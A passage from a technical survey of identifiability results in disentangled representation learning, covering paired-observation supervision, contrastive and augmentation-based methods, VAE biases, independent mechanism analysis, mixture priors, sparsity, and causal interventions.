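3. Copy the factors in S from z, redraw the other k from their original distributions, and call the result z′.
4. Produce the second observation with the same mixing function, x₂ = f(z′).

The learner receives only x₁ and x₂. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The factors have continuous distributions.
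- The mixing function f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The number k of redrawn factors is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
- For every factor i, two independent draws of S have a positive probability of sharing factor i and no other.

If a learned model has this form, satisfies these assumptions, and reproduces the true distribution of pairs exactly, then each of its latent variables is an invertible function of one true factor. The factors are therefore identified up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

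### Why the theorem holds

Suppose the squares also have a hue c, and one of the three factors changes in each pair. A model that fits the pairs must keep two of its three latent variables fixed within each pair.

In pairs that share position and half-width, the hue takes arbitrary new values, so the two latent variables that stay fixed must be functions of p and r alone. In pairs that share position and hue, the two fixed latent variables must be functions of p and c alone. One latent variable belongs to both groups, so it can depend only on p. The same argument isolates r and c. Locatello and colleagues prove the general case by intersecting sets of shared factors in this way, and the fourth assumption ensures that, for each factor, some intersection isolates it.

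Taken literally, that assumption rules out the sparsest changes. Two sets that each leave out k of d factors share at least d − 2k factors. With six factors and one change per pair, any two sets share at least four, so no two have exactly one factor in common. The argument still works if one intersects more sets. In this example, the five sets that contain a given factor have only that factor in common.

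### The training algorithm

The theorem assumes that the model fits the distribution of pairs perfectly and that k is known. To train on real data, Locatello and colleagues modified the β-VAE and added a rule that estimates the number of shared factors for each pair.

1. Encode both pictures. For each latent variable i, this gives two Gaussians, q(ẑᵢ | x₁) and q(ẑᵢ | x₂).
2. Compute δᵢ, the KL divergence between these two Gaussians.
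3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δᵢ. Treat every latent variable below the threshold as shared.
4. Replace the two Gaussians of each shared latent variable with one average. The Ada-GVAE averages the means and the variances. The Ada-ML-VAE multiplies the two Gaussian densities instead.
5. Decode both pictures from the resulting distributions, and adjust the networks to improve both reconstructions while keeping both sets of Gaussians close to the prior, with weight β.

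After averaging, a shared latent variable can take only one value for the pair, so the model must use the remaining latent variables to encode whatever differs between the pictures.

Suppose two pictures show squares with the same half-width in different positions, and the encoder has three latent variables, one of them unused. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance σ² is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ².

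| Latent variable | Mean and variance, picture 1 | Mean and variance, picture 2 | δᵢ | Mean and variance after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.80, 0.04 | −0.60, 0.04 | 24.5 | Not averaged |
| Half-width | 0.50, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.54, 0.04 |
| Unused | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.05, 1.00 |

The threshold is (24.5 + 0.005)/2 ≈ 12.25, so the Ada-GVAE averages the half-width and the unused variable but not the position. The Ada-ML-VAE would also give the half-width a mean of 0.54, but a variance of 0.02.

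Locatello and colleagues write that the threshold always gives the right k if the encoder is disentangled, but the changes must also be of similar size. If the half-width in the example had changed too, with its mean moving from 0.50 to 0.90, its divergence would be 2.0. This is far below the threshold of 12.25, so the algorithm would average the half-width over the pair even though it had changed.

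The rule can also fail to correct an entangled encoder. Suppose the first two latent variables encode the left and right edges, and only the position changes. Both edges then move by the same amount. If each mean shifts by 1.4, both divergences are 24.5, so the algorithm treats both variables as changed and averages neither. If it were restricted to one changed variable, it would have to average one of the edges, which would spoil the reconstruction. The theorem excludes this encoding because it fixes k, but the practical algorithm estimates k. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove recovery for arbitrary data with an estimated k, and rely on experiments instead.

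### Results and selection without labels

The experiments used dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D. Locatello and colleagues built the pairs by redrawing k randomly chosen factors, with k either fixed between 1 and d − 1 or random for every pair. They trained 6,000 models on pairs, using their two adaptive methods and the two older methods these extend, GVAE and ML-VAE, which require the shared factors to be known. They ran each method with six values of β and ten random seeds. For comparison, they used 9,000 models trained without pairs, covering the six objectives of the earlier study with 50 seeds each.

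The table gives median DCI Disentanglement scores when k was random. The second column shows whichever of the six unsupervised objectives had the highest median on each data set.

| Data set | Best unsupervised objective | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 29.4% | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
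| MPI3D | 28.7% | 28.5% | 40.1% |

The Ada-GVAE did better on all five data sets, though only slightly on SmallNORB. Other scores were less favourable. On MPI3D its median MIG was 28.4%, against 28.6% for FactorVAE, and on SmallNORB its FactorVAE score was 55.5%, against 68.0% for DIP-VAE-I. The best β was usually 1, which gives the ordinary VAE objective, so the extra pressure towards independence that unsupervised methods rely on was mostly unnecessary.

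Pairs helped most when only one factor changed between the two observations. As the number of changed factors, k, rose, the results approached those of an ordinary β-VAE. When only one factor had changed, knowing which one generally improved the scores further. But when several had changed and the GVAE was given only one of them, its performance fell because it treated all the others as shared.

With paired observations, the reconstruction error on the pairs identified the good runs fairly well, whereas in the unlabelled setting no quantity computable without labels did so dependably. Models with a lower error generally had higher disentanglement scores, and Locatello and colleagues used this error to choose among their own models. The models they chose were competitive with unsupervised models they had selected using labels. A lower error also went with more accurate classifiers, fairer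 predictions, and faster learning on an abstract reasoning task when examples were few.

In another test, the classifier's training images all had the same value of one factor, such as only red objects, while the test images had every other value. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test set, but models with lower reconstruction error tended to do better on this test too.

Training used no labels, but the researchers needed to know the factors to construct the pairs. Even for the real photographs in MPI3D, they chose which factors to redraw. This control is missing in ordinary video, where every factor may change a little between two frames, whereas in the model some stay exactly the same. The factors are also independent in the model, but if they cause one another, an intervention on one can change others.

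### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines how much a given kind of pair guarantees about the factor its members share, when the learner knows which factor that is. The paper splits disentanglement into two properties. A latent variable is consistent with a factor if the factor never changes while the latent variable stays fixed. It is restricted to a factor if changing the latent variable changes no other factor. It disentangles the factor if it has both properties.

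Suppose a model uses two latent variables, a and b, to draw squares with position p and half-width r. If p = a and r = a + b, then a is consistent with position, because fixing a fixes p. But a is not restricted to position, because changing a also changes r. If instead p = a + b and r = b, then a is restricted to position, because changing a changes only p. But a is not consistent with position, because b also changes p.

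Shu and colleagues proved what a model guarantees about one factor if it exactly matches the distribution of each kind of data.

| What the learner receives | Guarantee for the factor |
|---|---|
| Pictures labelled with the factor's value | Consistency |
| Pairs that share the factor | Consistency |
| Pairs with a label for which picture has the larger value | Consistency |
| Pairs in which only this factor differs | Restrictiveness |

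None of these alone guarantees both properties. Even exact labels for position allow the model with p = a and r = a + b, since a equals the label and setting b = r − a gives the correct half-width.

Guarantees for several factors can be combined. If a group of latent variables is consistent with its factors, the remaining latent variables are restricted to theirs. If either property holds for two groups, it also holds for their union and intersection. For example, pairs in which position and half-width change, together with pairs in which half-width and hue change, guarantee that one latent variable is restricted to half-width. Full disentanglement is equivalent to consistency for every factor, and also to restrictiveness for every factor.

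To test these predictions, Shu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. On Shapes3D, the targeted property generally appeared where the theory predicted it. One of six tests of the intersection rule failed, and they traced this to a hyperparameter that had kept the generator from matching the data. Training on pairs that covered every factor gave consistently high MIG scores on all five data sets.

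Across 864 of the Shapes3D models, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' inductive bias. They suggest that it misled earlier researchers into crediting supervision when labels or shared factors produced disentanglement in practice.

### Data augmentation: content and style

Self-supervised learning often makes its own pairs by applying random changes, called data augmentations, to a picture, such as cropping it or distorting its colours. It then trains an encoder to give both versions similar representations. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into a content block, c, which the augmentations never change, and a style block, s, which they can change. If the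 augmentation shifts squares sideways, half-width is content and position is style.

Unlike the pairs above, every pair in this setting keeps the same factors fixed, so intersecting different sets of fixed factors cannot isolate a single factor. But the factors no longer need to be independent, and content may even cause style.

Making the two representations similar is not enough, because an encoder that returns the same output for every picture does this perfectly. The main theorem therefore concerns encoders that minimise

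E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²] − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the altered picture and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and have as many coordinates as the content. The mixing function must again be smooth and invertible, and the factors must have a positive density. Each style factor must also have some chance of changing, with a distribution that covers all small changes around its original value.

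Under these conditions, the encoder returns an invertible function of the content block and nothing about the style. The proof applies the Darmois construction to the content alone, which gives outputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. These outputs minimise the objective because they have the highest possible entropy and are identical for both pictures. Any other minimiser must share both properties, so it can't depend on style, which would make its outputs differ between the pictures, or discard content, which would make them non-uniform. But the construction mixes the content factors, so the theorem separates content from style but not the content factors from each other.

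In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the content with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. They measured this with a nonlinear predictor because the theorem guarantees recovery of content only up to an invertible function. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the factors were independent and every style factor changed. It rose to 0.80 when style depended on content, as expected, since content then helps to predict style. It was 0.37 when the factors were dependent only within each block. Content doesn't help to predict style in that case, so the encoder must have kept some information about style.

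They then rendered images of seven kinds of object, with all the factors known. When they generated pairs by changing the factors directly, the representation always revealed the kind of object. Image augmentations gave less consistent results. With small crops alone, the score was 0.14 for the kind of object and 1.00 for background colour. Cropping leaves the background colour unchanged, so the encoder could match the two versions by colour and ignore the object's shape. The score for the kind of object was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 1.00 with both augmentations.

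Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that combining crops and colour distortion leaves object class as the only content. However, the representation learned with that combination predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. Their simulations suggest one reason: an encoder with more outputs than the content needs uses the surplus for style, since this raises the entropy. The encoder for the rendered images always had eight outputs. They also point out that the choice of augmentations determines what counts as content, which matters in fields such as medical imaging, where a discarded detail may be important.

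### Contrastive learning and rotations

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, gave conditions under which a self-supervised method recovers all the factors up to a rotation. Contrastive learning uses positive pairs, such as two versions of one picture, and negative pairs, which combine unrelated pictures. For a positive pair (x, x̃) and M unrelated pictures xᵢ⁻, a common objective is to minimise the average of

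−log [exp(g(x)·g(x̃)/τ) / (exp(g(x)·g(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(g(x)·g(xᵢ⁻)/τ))],

where g returns vectors of fixed length and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the representations in positive pairs point in similar directions and those in negative pairs do not.

The theorem assumes that the factor vector z is uniform on a sphere and that its positive partner z̃, given z, follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). Partners then cluster around z, more tightly for larger κ, and spread equally in all directions. The proof has three steps, with h = g ∘ f as before.

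1. As M grows, minimising the loss becomes equivalent to matching the true distribution of partners with one whose density is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ).
2. If the encoder is flexible enough to match them exactly, then h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for all pairs, so h preserves dot products up to a constant.
3. A map on the sphere with this property is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection and a change of scale.

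The rotation remains because the partners spread equally in all directions, so the pairs don't distinguish one set of axes from another. Sparse changes remove this ambiguity. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a matching objective recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale if the factors are uniform in a box and z̃ has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the sum of the absolute changes. For a change of 1 in a single factor, this sum is 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into two changes of 0.71, which sum to 1.41. The rotated change therefore has a lower probability density, so the rotation is detectable from the pairs.

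With ten simulated factors and assumed distributions that matched the true ones, the encoder reached an R² of 99.4%, and R² stayed above 98% when the assumed distributions were wrong. The MCC, which measures recovery of individual factors, was above 98% in most settings, but between 44% and 60% when the encoder's outputs were unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of partners was Gaussian.

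Zimmermann and colleagues also rendered 250,000 images of an object with ten known factors. Their encoder reached an R² of 96.7% when they used a suitable objective and generated each image's partner by sampling its factors. With standard image augmentations and the usual normalised outputs, the R² fell to 45.5%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the distribution that the objective assumes and the one that augmentations produce. The content factors in the previous theorem illustrate such a mismatch, because augmentations never change them and so cannot produce partners that spread equally in all directions.

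For natural images, nobody can check the condition directly, because it concerns the distribution of unobserved factors. Checking the learned representation is not enough either. Even if its pairs followed the required distribution, the true factors could be a nonlinear function of the learned variables and violate the condition.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the method on pedestrian outlines from driving videos, for which they could compute the MCC, using nearby frames as positive pairs. With frames 0.05 seconds apart and unbounded outputs, an objective based on the Laplace distribution reached an MCC of 77.1%, against 58.3% for a Gaussian one. At 0.15 seconds, the scores were 79.4% and 60.2%. They chose the Laplace distribution because of earlier evidence that only a few factors change much between neighbouring frames.

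## Identifiability from restrictions on how the data are generated (2019–2026)

When a data set has no time segments, labels or pairs, only assumptions about the generating process can rule out false factors. The proof of the impossibility theorem takes a map m that mixes the factors without changing their distribution, then replaces the mixing function f with f ∘ m⁻¹ so that the data distribution stays the same. An assumption blocks the proof if f ∘ m⁻¹ violates it for every such m. Researchers have tried assumptions about the shape of the mixing function, the distribution of the factors, and the number of variables that each factor affects. Ordinary VAEs also favour mixing functions of a particular shape, although nobody designed them to.

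### Why VAEs sometimes find the true factors

With a standard Gaussian prior, rotating the latent variables and undoing the rotation in the decoder leaves log p(x) unchanged. It also leaves the training objective unchanged if the encoder can output any Gaussian. But the usual encoder outputs one variance per latent variable and no covariances. Rotating a Gaussian with unequal variances creates covariances, so this encoder cannot represent the rotated Gaussian, and the objective depends on the angle. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, worked out which angle gives the best value of the objective.

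Early in training, the latent variables separate into unused ones, which carry only noise, and used ones, whose noise is small. For a used latent variable with variance σⱼ², the KL term contains −½ log σⱼ², so precision has a price. Noise also damages the reconstruction. Let cⱼ be column j of the decoder's Jacobian, which is the rate at which the output changes with latent variable j. The noise adds an expected squared error of about

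σ₁²‖c₁‖² + … + σ_d²‖c_d‖².

When the penalty is fixed, so is the product of the variances. The sum is then smallest when all its terms are equal, and this minimum grows with the product of the column lengths, ‖c₁‖ · … · ‖c_d‖. Rotating the latent variables changes the column lengths but not the volume that the columns span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, and equals it only if the columns are perpendicular. Training therefore favours latent variables that change the output in perpendicular directions.

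Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a linear decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), whose squared lengths are 50 and 3. If the two standard deviations must multiply to 1, the smallest possible error is 2√150 ≈ 24.5. A 45-degree rotation changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest error to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so a rotation by about 5 degrees would lower the error to 2√134 ≈ 23.2.

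For a linear decoder, the best rotation gives the axes of principal component analysis (PCA), the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. For a nonlinear decoder, the same holds around each observation. These directions match the true factors only if the factors change the observation in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. If two perpendicular columns of the decoder's Jacobian have equal length, they stay perpendicular under any rotation that mixes them, and the objective does not depend on the angle.

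The white squares meet both conditions, provided their outlines are slightly blurred so that the pixels change smoothly. Moving a square to the right darkens pixels along its left side and brightens pixels along its right side. Enlarging it brightens pixels along all four sides. The left and right sides contribute opposite amounts to the inner product, so the two changes are perpendicular. Enlarging changes four sides and moving changes only two, so the column for half-width has twice the squared length of the column for position. When position and half-width are independent Gaussians with equal spread, VAE training therefore favours them over the positions of the left and right edges, which is wrong if the program that drew the squares generated them from the edge positions.

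Widening the strip of fixed height moves only its left and right sides. The Jacobian columns for position and half-width therefore have equal length, so the VAE objective does not distinguish this pair of factors from the positions of the left and right edges.

Two experiments support the explanation by removing the restriction on the encoder. Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder of a β-VAE output covariances, and the average disentanglement score on dSprites, measured with a variant of the MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder, which has no noise, scored 0.09. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the encoder's Gaussian with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can produce much more flexible distributions. Over ten seeds, the average DCI Disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from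 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. A flexible encoder can match the factorised prior more closely, so the scores should have risen if independence alone produced disentanglement.

Rolínek and colleagues also found that, among runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those with columns closer to perpendicular had higher scores. Differences in alignment may therefore explain part of the variation between seeds that Locatello and colleagues measured.

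### Mixing functions that preserve volume, distance or angle

A VAE's bias only favors some solutions, but a proof of identifiability needs a restriction that excludes every false one. Suppose two mixing functions f and f′ satisfy the restriction and produce the same data. Then h = f′⁻¹ ∘ f converts the factors of one model into those of the other, and the restriction on f and f′ becomes a restriction on h. The proof must show that no h that mixes factors can satisfy that restriction and still produce independent factors.

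Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume is not enough to identify the factors. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that every volume-preserving mixing function has a family of false alternatives that also preserve volume, even if the distribution of the factors is known. The paper compares such functions to an incompressible fluid, which can be stirred without changing its volume, whereas a solid can only turn and shift.

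A local isometry, the counterpart of the solid, has a Jacobian whose columns are perpendicular and of length one. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an example, since it bends the sheet without stretching it. If f and f′ are both local isometries, so is h. Because h maps between spaces of the same dimension, it must be a single rotation or reflection followed by a shift. This rules out the false solutions of the nonlinear problem, which rotate the factors by different amounts at different points. The problem then reduces to linear ICA, so independent factors are identifiable up to order, sign and shift if at most one is Gaussian. The paper credits this result to Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021).

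Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the assumption is trivial when there are as many observed variables as factors, because f is then a rotation or reflection and a shift. It becomes interesting when there are more pixels than factors, as with the blurred strip, whose two edges change the picture at the same constant rate wherever they are. If the strip is a sign whose position and half-width are independent and uniform, the position and half-width are identifiable among local isometries. If it is a gap between two doors whose edges are independent and uniform, the edges are identifiable. The choice between these two pairs of factors remains open only in the Gaussian case.

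The map from a square's position p and size r to the picture is not a local isometry, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. But the map from (p, √2 r) to the picture is conformal, which is a weaker condition. A conformal map preserves angles, so the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and equally long at each point, though their length can vary from point to point. Moving and growing a square change the picture in perpendicular directions. If size is measured by r, the growth column has twice the squared length of a movement column for every square. Measuring size by √2 r makes the lengths equal.

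Hyvarinen and Pajunen's 1999 result for conformal maps of two factors left a rotation undetermined. *Function Classes* removes this ambiguity, provided the factors lie in bounded intervals and their densities are bounded above and below. It also covers three or more factors, at most one of which may be Gaussian. In both cases, the factors are identified up to order, sign, shift and one common scale.

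The proof for three or more factors uses a theorem by Liouville that limits h to combinations of rotations or reflections, shifts, a change of scale and an inversion, which turns a sphere inside out. The argument is simpler for uniform factors. Simon and colleagues note that h must then preserve volume as well as angles, so it cannot stretch space, which again leaves linear ICA.

The scrambled program for the uniform squares fails this test. At picture A, where p = 4 and r = 12, small changes in the program's factors p̂ and r̂ alter the picture in directions about 132 degrees apart. Rescaling p̂ or r̂ cannot make the angle 90 degrees.

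### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues proposed keeping only the requirement that the columns be perpendicular, and called the approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA). The idea comes from work on causality, where researchers often assume that the separate mechanisms of a process carry no information about each other. Here a factor's mechanism is how it changes the observation. Requiring only perpendicular columns is a much weaker assumption than conformality. For example, the map from a rectangle's position, width and height to the observation satisfies it, apart from a small overlap at the corners, but no rescaling of these three factors makes the map conformal.

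*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that a 2021 theorem rules out the Darmois construction without needing an auxiliary variable. The construction has a triangular Jacobian, so its inverse, the false mixing function, has one too. The last column of the inverse's Jacobian has a single non-zero entry, and IMA requires the columns to be perpendicular, so every other column must have a zero in that row. Repeating this for the remaining columns leaves only the diagonal. The Darmois construction can therefore satisfy IMA only if each observed variable depends on a single output, which requires the observed variables to be independent.

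Some false solutions remain. Suppose the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points in the plane are independent Gaussians with equal spread. These coordinates satisfy IMA because moving sideways is perpendicular to moving up. But distance from the centre and direction are also independent, and they satisfy IMA too, because moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the centre. Both descriptions therefore fit the data, though each mixes the factors of the other. *Function Classes* extends the example to every smooth distribution unchanged by rotation. It treats such cases as exceptional, partly because direction is undefined at the centre.

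The paper also proves a weaker property called local identifiability. Suppose the mixing function changes smoothly over time and always satisfies IMA. If it is known at the starting time, and near the boundary of the factors' range at all later times, then the data determine it throughout. Without the IMA condition, infinitely many smooth deformations would fit the data. The theorem does not rule out false solutions that no smooth change connects to the true one, although the paper conjectures that typical cases are identifiable.

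In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) connected IMA to VAEs. They measure how far a mixing function is from satisfying IMA by

c = log‖c₁‖ + … + log‖c_d‖ − log|det J|.

By Hadamard's inequality, c is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. They prove that, as the decoder's noise shrinks, the best achievable VAE objective approaches log p(x) − c. The proof assumes a flexible encoder, a log-concave factorised prior such as the Gaussian, and as many observed variables as latent ones. The VAE's gap from the true log-likelihood, usually considered a defect, thus penalises entangled decoders.

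The same formula shows how small the penalty can be. Pictures have more pixels than factors, so the formula must use the volume that the columns span instead of the determinant. For the Gaussian squares, c is 0 for position and half-width and ½ ln(9/8) ≈ 0.06 for the edges. Ordinary differences in reconstruction quality between runs could outweigh an advantage of 0.06 per picture. At picture A, the scrambled program has a c of about 0.30.

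### A claim of full identifiability in 2026

Simon and colleagues claim to prove full identifiability, up to the order of the factors and an invertible function of each, for mixing functions whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns. They present this as a challenge to the "prevailing impossibility claims", but the 2018 theorem does not rule out identifiability under restrictions like this one.

Besides perpendicular columns, the result requires the mixing function to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and to behave well up to the boundary of the factors' range. It also restricts R, the rotation between the column directions of any two mixing functions in the class. If R does not vary when one factor changes at a time, it must not vary when several change together.

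The proof rescales each factor so that together they fill a cube. The map between two solutions must send faces of the cube to faces, which forces R to be a signed reordering along every edge. At a corner, R is therefore constant along each coordinate direction. The extra condition also makes its mixed derivatives zero there. A real-analytic function whose derivatives are all zero at a point is constant, so R is constant and the two solutions differ only in the order and scaling of their factors.

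Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a violation would mean that a mechanism belongs to a group of factors but to no single factor. But the condition compares two mixing functions, so nobody can check it by studying the true process alone. It also excludes by assumption some false solutions that a proof would otherwise have to eliminate.

The factors can be dependent in this result, as long as every combination of their values can occur. Altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. The uniform squares meet the requirement if the factors are position and half-width, but not if they are the edges, because the position of one edge limits where the other can be. The factors that meet the requirement can also be unexpected. On a rectangular field, every combination of a player's horizontal and vertical coordinates is possible,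 but on the bend of a running track, the coordinates that combine freely are the distance from the centre of the bend and the angle around it.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. The unconstrained flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Adding a penalty on c improved the MCC substantially, often to nearly 1, and worked about as well for dependent factors. The data came from mixing functions with perpendicular columns, so the experiments test the method where its assumption holds and do not show whether natural images satisfy it. Simon and colleagues say that enforcing the assumption efficiently in high dimensions remains an open problem.

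### Mixture priors and inferred labels

A fixed prior can help when the mixing function is also restricted, but it is not enough on its own. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) assume that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant within each of several regions. ReLU networks are piecewise affine. The latent variables may be dependent, and the number of Gaussians may be unknown.

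Where the decoder is affine, the data density is a stretched and shifted Gaussian mixture. This density is analytic, so its values in a small region determine it everywhere. Two models that fit the same data must therefore have the same prior up to an affine map. Under a stronger condition on the decoder, their decoders also agree up to that map. The rotated-Gaussian construction fails for uniform factors because it transforms them with Φ and its inverse, which are nonlinear, so the false decoder is curved rather than piecewise affine. For standard Gaussian factors, the construction is just a rotation, so the false decoder stays piecewise affine and the ambiguity remains.

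Further conditions on the prior leave only the order, scale and shift of the factors undetermined. The clusters of the mixture can provide the missing information, much as the time segments of the video did. A second cluster rules out the edges as the factors if only the position varies more in it than in the first, but not if position and half-width both vary more by the same amount.

A model can easily use a piecewise affine decoder, but the guarantee applies to the true factors only if the real process is also piecewise affine. Kivva and colleagues also stress that their models can approximate any distribution, and this flexibility weakens the guarantee in practice. With enough regions, a piecewise affine decoder can approximate the scrambled program arbitrarily closely. Its pictures would then have almost exactly the same distribution as those of the direct program, and a finite data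 set would not be enough to tell the two apart.

In *I Don't Need u* (2021), Willetts and Paige had already tested whether a model can infer the auxiliary variable instead of observing it. They used VaDE, a VAE whose prior is a learned Gaussian mixture, with the cluster replacing the label u. They trained 480 models on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, and compared VaDE with ordinary VAEs and with iVAEs that received the class labels. Because the true factors of these images are unknown, they computed the MCC between runs with different seeds.

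The scores of VaDE and the iVAE did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.42). Both differed significantly from the ordinary VAE's (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03), but Willetts and Paige think the latter difference is probably too small to matter in practice. They report 55 pairs for every ten runs, although ten runs form only 45 distinct pairs. If the other ten compare a run with itself, all the scores are somewhat too high.

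The experiment measures statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability. Willetts and Paige note that one can cluster handwritten digits by value, stroke thickness or slant, and each clustering can lead to a different representation.

### Sparse influence

Another assumption is that each factor affects only some of the observed variables, so the Jacobian of the mixing function contains many zeros. Mixing the factors usually makes the Jacobian denser, so a method can look for the sparsest Jacobian that fits the data. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) reports that one study of this kind proved identifiability without auxiliary variables or statistical independence. This approach cannot separate factors that all affect the same variables, so the zeros must have a suitable pattern. Kivva and colleagues mention related work by Moran and others that combines sparsity with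 anchor features, observed variables that depend on a single factor. Sparse dictionaries rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which few factors are active in each observation.

For the strip, each edge affects only the pixels near it, while position and half-width each affect the pixels at both ends, so a sparsity assumption selects the edges as the factors. That choice is correct for the gap between two doors but wrong for the sign, even when the sign's position and half-width are uniform and a local isometry assumption would recover them. Sparsity is easier to defend when it has a physical reason, as when each sensor in a network receives only nearby sources.

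Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) instead assume what they call mechanism sparsity, meaning that each factor depends on only a few of the earlier factors or on a few observed actions. They also assume that the factors at one time step are independent given the past and the actions. Suppose one button shifts a square and another enlarges it. Describing the square by its position and half-width gives two links between buttons and factors, while describing it by its left and right edges gives four, because each button moves both edges. If the data have already determined the factors up to a linear map, choosing the model with the fewest links recovers position and half-width. If each button moved a different edge, the same rule would select the edges.

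The links must also distinguish the factors. If every button both shifts and enlarges the square, counting links may not separate position from half-width. Unlike the other assumptions in this section, mechanism sparsity requires time-ordered observations, and often a record of the actions, so it resembles methods that use an auxiliary variable. But someone who controls the actions can partly test the assumption.

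| Assumption about the process | Assumption about the factors | Guarantee | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing preserves volume | Independent, even with known distributions | None | Infinitely many mixtures |
| Local isometry | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Every factor recovered | Order, sign, shift |
| Conformal map | Independent; at most one Gaussian, or bounded intervals if there are two factors | Every factor recovered | Order, sign, shift, one common scale |
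| Perpendicular columns (IMA) | Independent | No smooth path to a false solution if the mixing near the boundary is known | Order, a function of each factor, and possibly isolated false solutions |
| Perpendicular columns, real-analytic mixing, no purely joint variation | All combinations of values occur | Every factor recovered, according to Simon and colleagues | Order, an invertible function of each factor |
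| Piecewise affine mixing | Gaussian mixture | Distribution of the factors recovered | An affine map, or only order, scale and shift under stronger conditions |
| Cluster label inferred by the model | Gaussian mixture | No theorem from Willetts and Paige, only measured agreement between runs | Which clusters the model finds, and so which factors |
| Sparse mixing | Zeros in a pattern that separates the factors | Every factor recovered | Order, an invertible function of each factor |
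| Sparse dependence on past factors or actions | Independent given the past and the actions, with links that separate them | Every factor recovered | Order, an invertible function of each factor |

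## Causally related factors and interventions (since 2021)

Most of the guarantees so far require the factors to be independent, at least within each time segment or class. Factors that cause one another violate this. Suppose squares come closer to the camera as they move to the right, so that position affects size. Let p and r now stand for the deviations of position and half-width from their averages, and let r = p/2 + e, where p and e are independent standard Gaussians. The correlation between p and r is then 0.45, so no encoder with independent outputs can return both. It could return p and e, where e is the part of the size that position does not explain, but moving a square without resizing it would change e.

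Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, treat variables as distinct if someone could intervene on each one separately, rather than if they are independent. For example, people regard a sink and a mirror as separate things although the two often appear in the same photograph, and someone could take down the mirror and leave the sink. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables from raw data, together with the causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Papers in the field usually cite a 2021 article by Schölkopf and others for this aim.

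### Interventions and environments

In the usual model, the causal graph has no cycles, each latent variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. The joint density is then a product with one factor per variable, which for the squares is p(p, r) = p(p) p(r | p). An intervention replaces the factors of the variables it targets and leaves the other factors and the mixing function unchanged. Changing the distribution of position therefore also changes the sizes, because size still depends on position in the same way, but changing the rule for size does not affect position.

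Squires and colleagues distinguish three types of intervention, from most to least general.

| Intervention | Effect on the target | Example for half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Changes how the target depends on its causes | r = p/5 + e |
| Perfect, or hard | Removes the dependence, but the target can still vary at random | r = e |
| Do-intervention | Sets the target to a fixed value | r = 0 |

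A soft intervention that keeps some of a factor's dependence on its causes is also called imperfect. An environment is a data set collected under one intervention or, if it is observational, under none.

The target of an intervention may be unknown. For example, a biologist may know which gene an experiment disabled but not which latent variable this changed. Some theorems require knowing only which environments share a target, not the targets themselves. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, show that if every intervention targets a single variable, this is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabeling the variables.

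### One intervention per variable in the linear case

Squires and colleagues study a linear causal model with linear mixing. They prove that data from an observational environment and from one perfect intervention on each latent variable determine the variables and the causal graph. The learner does not need to know which variable each intervention targets.

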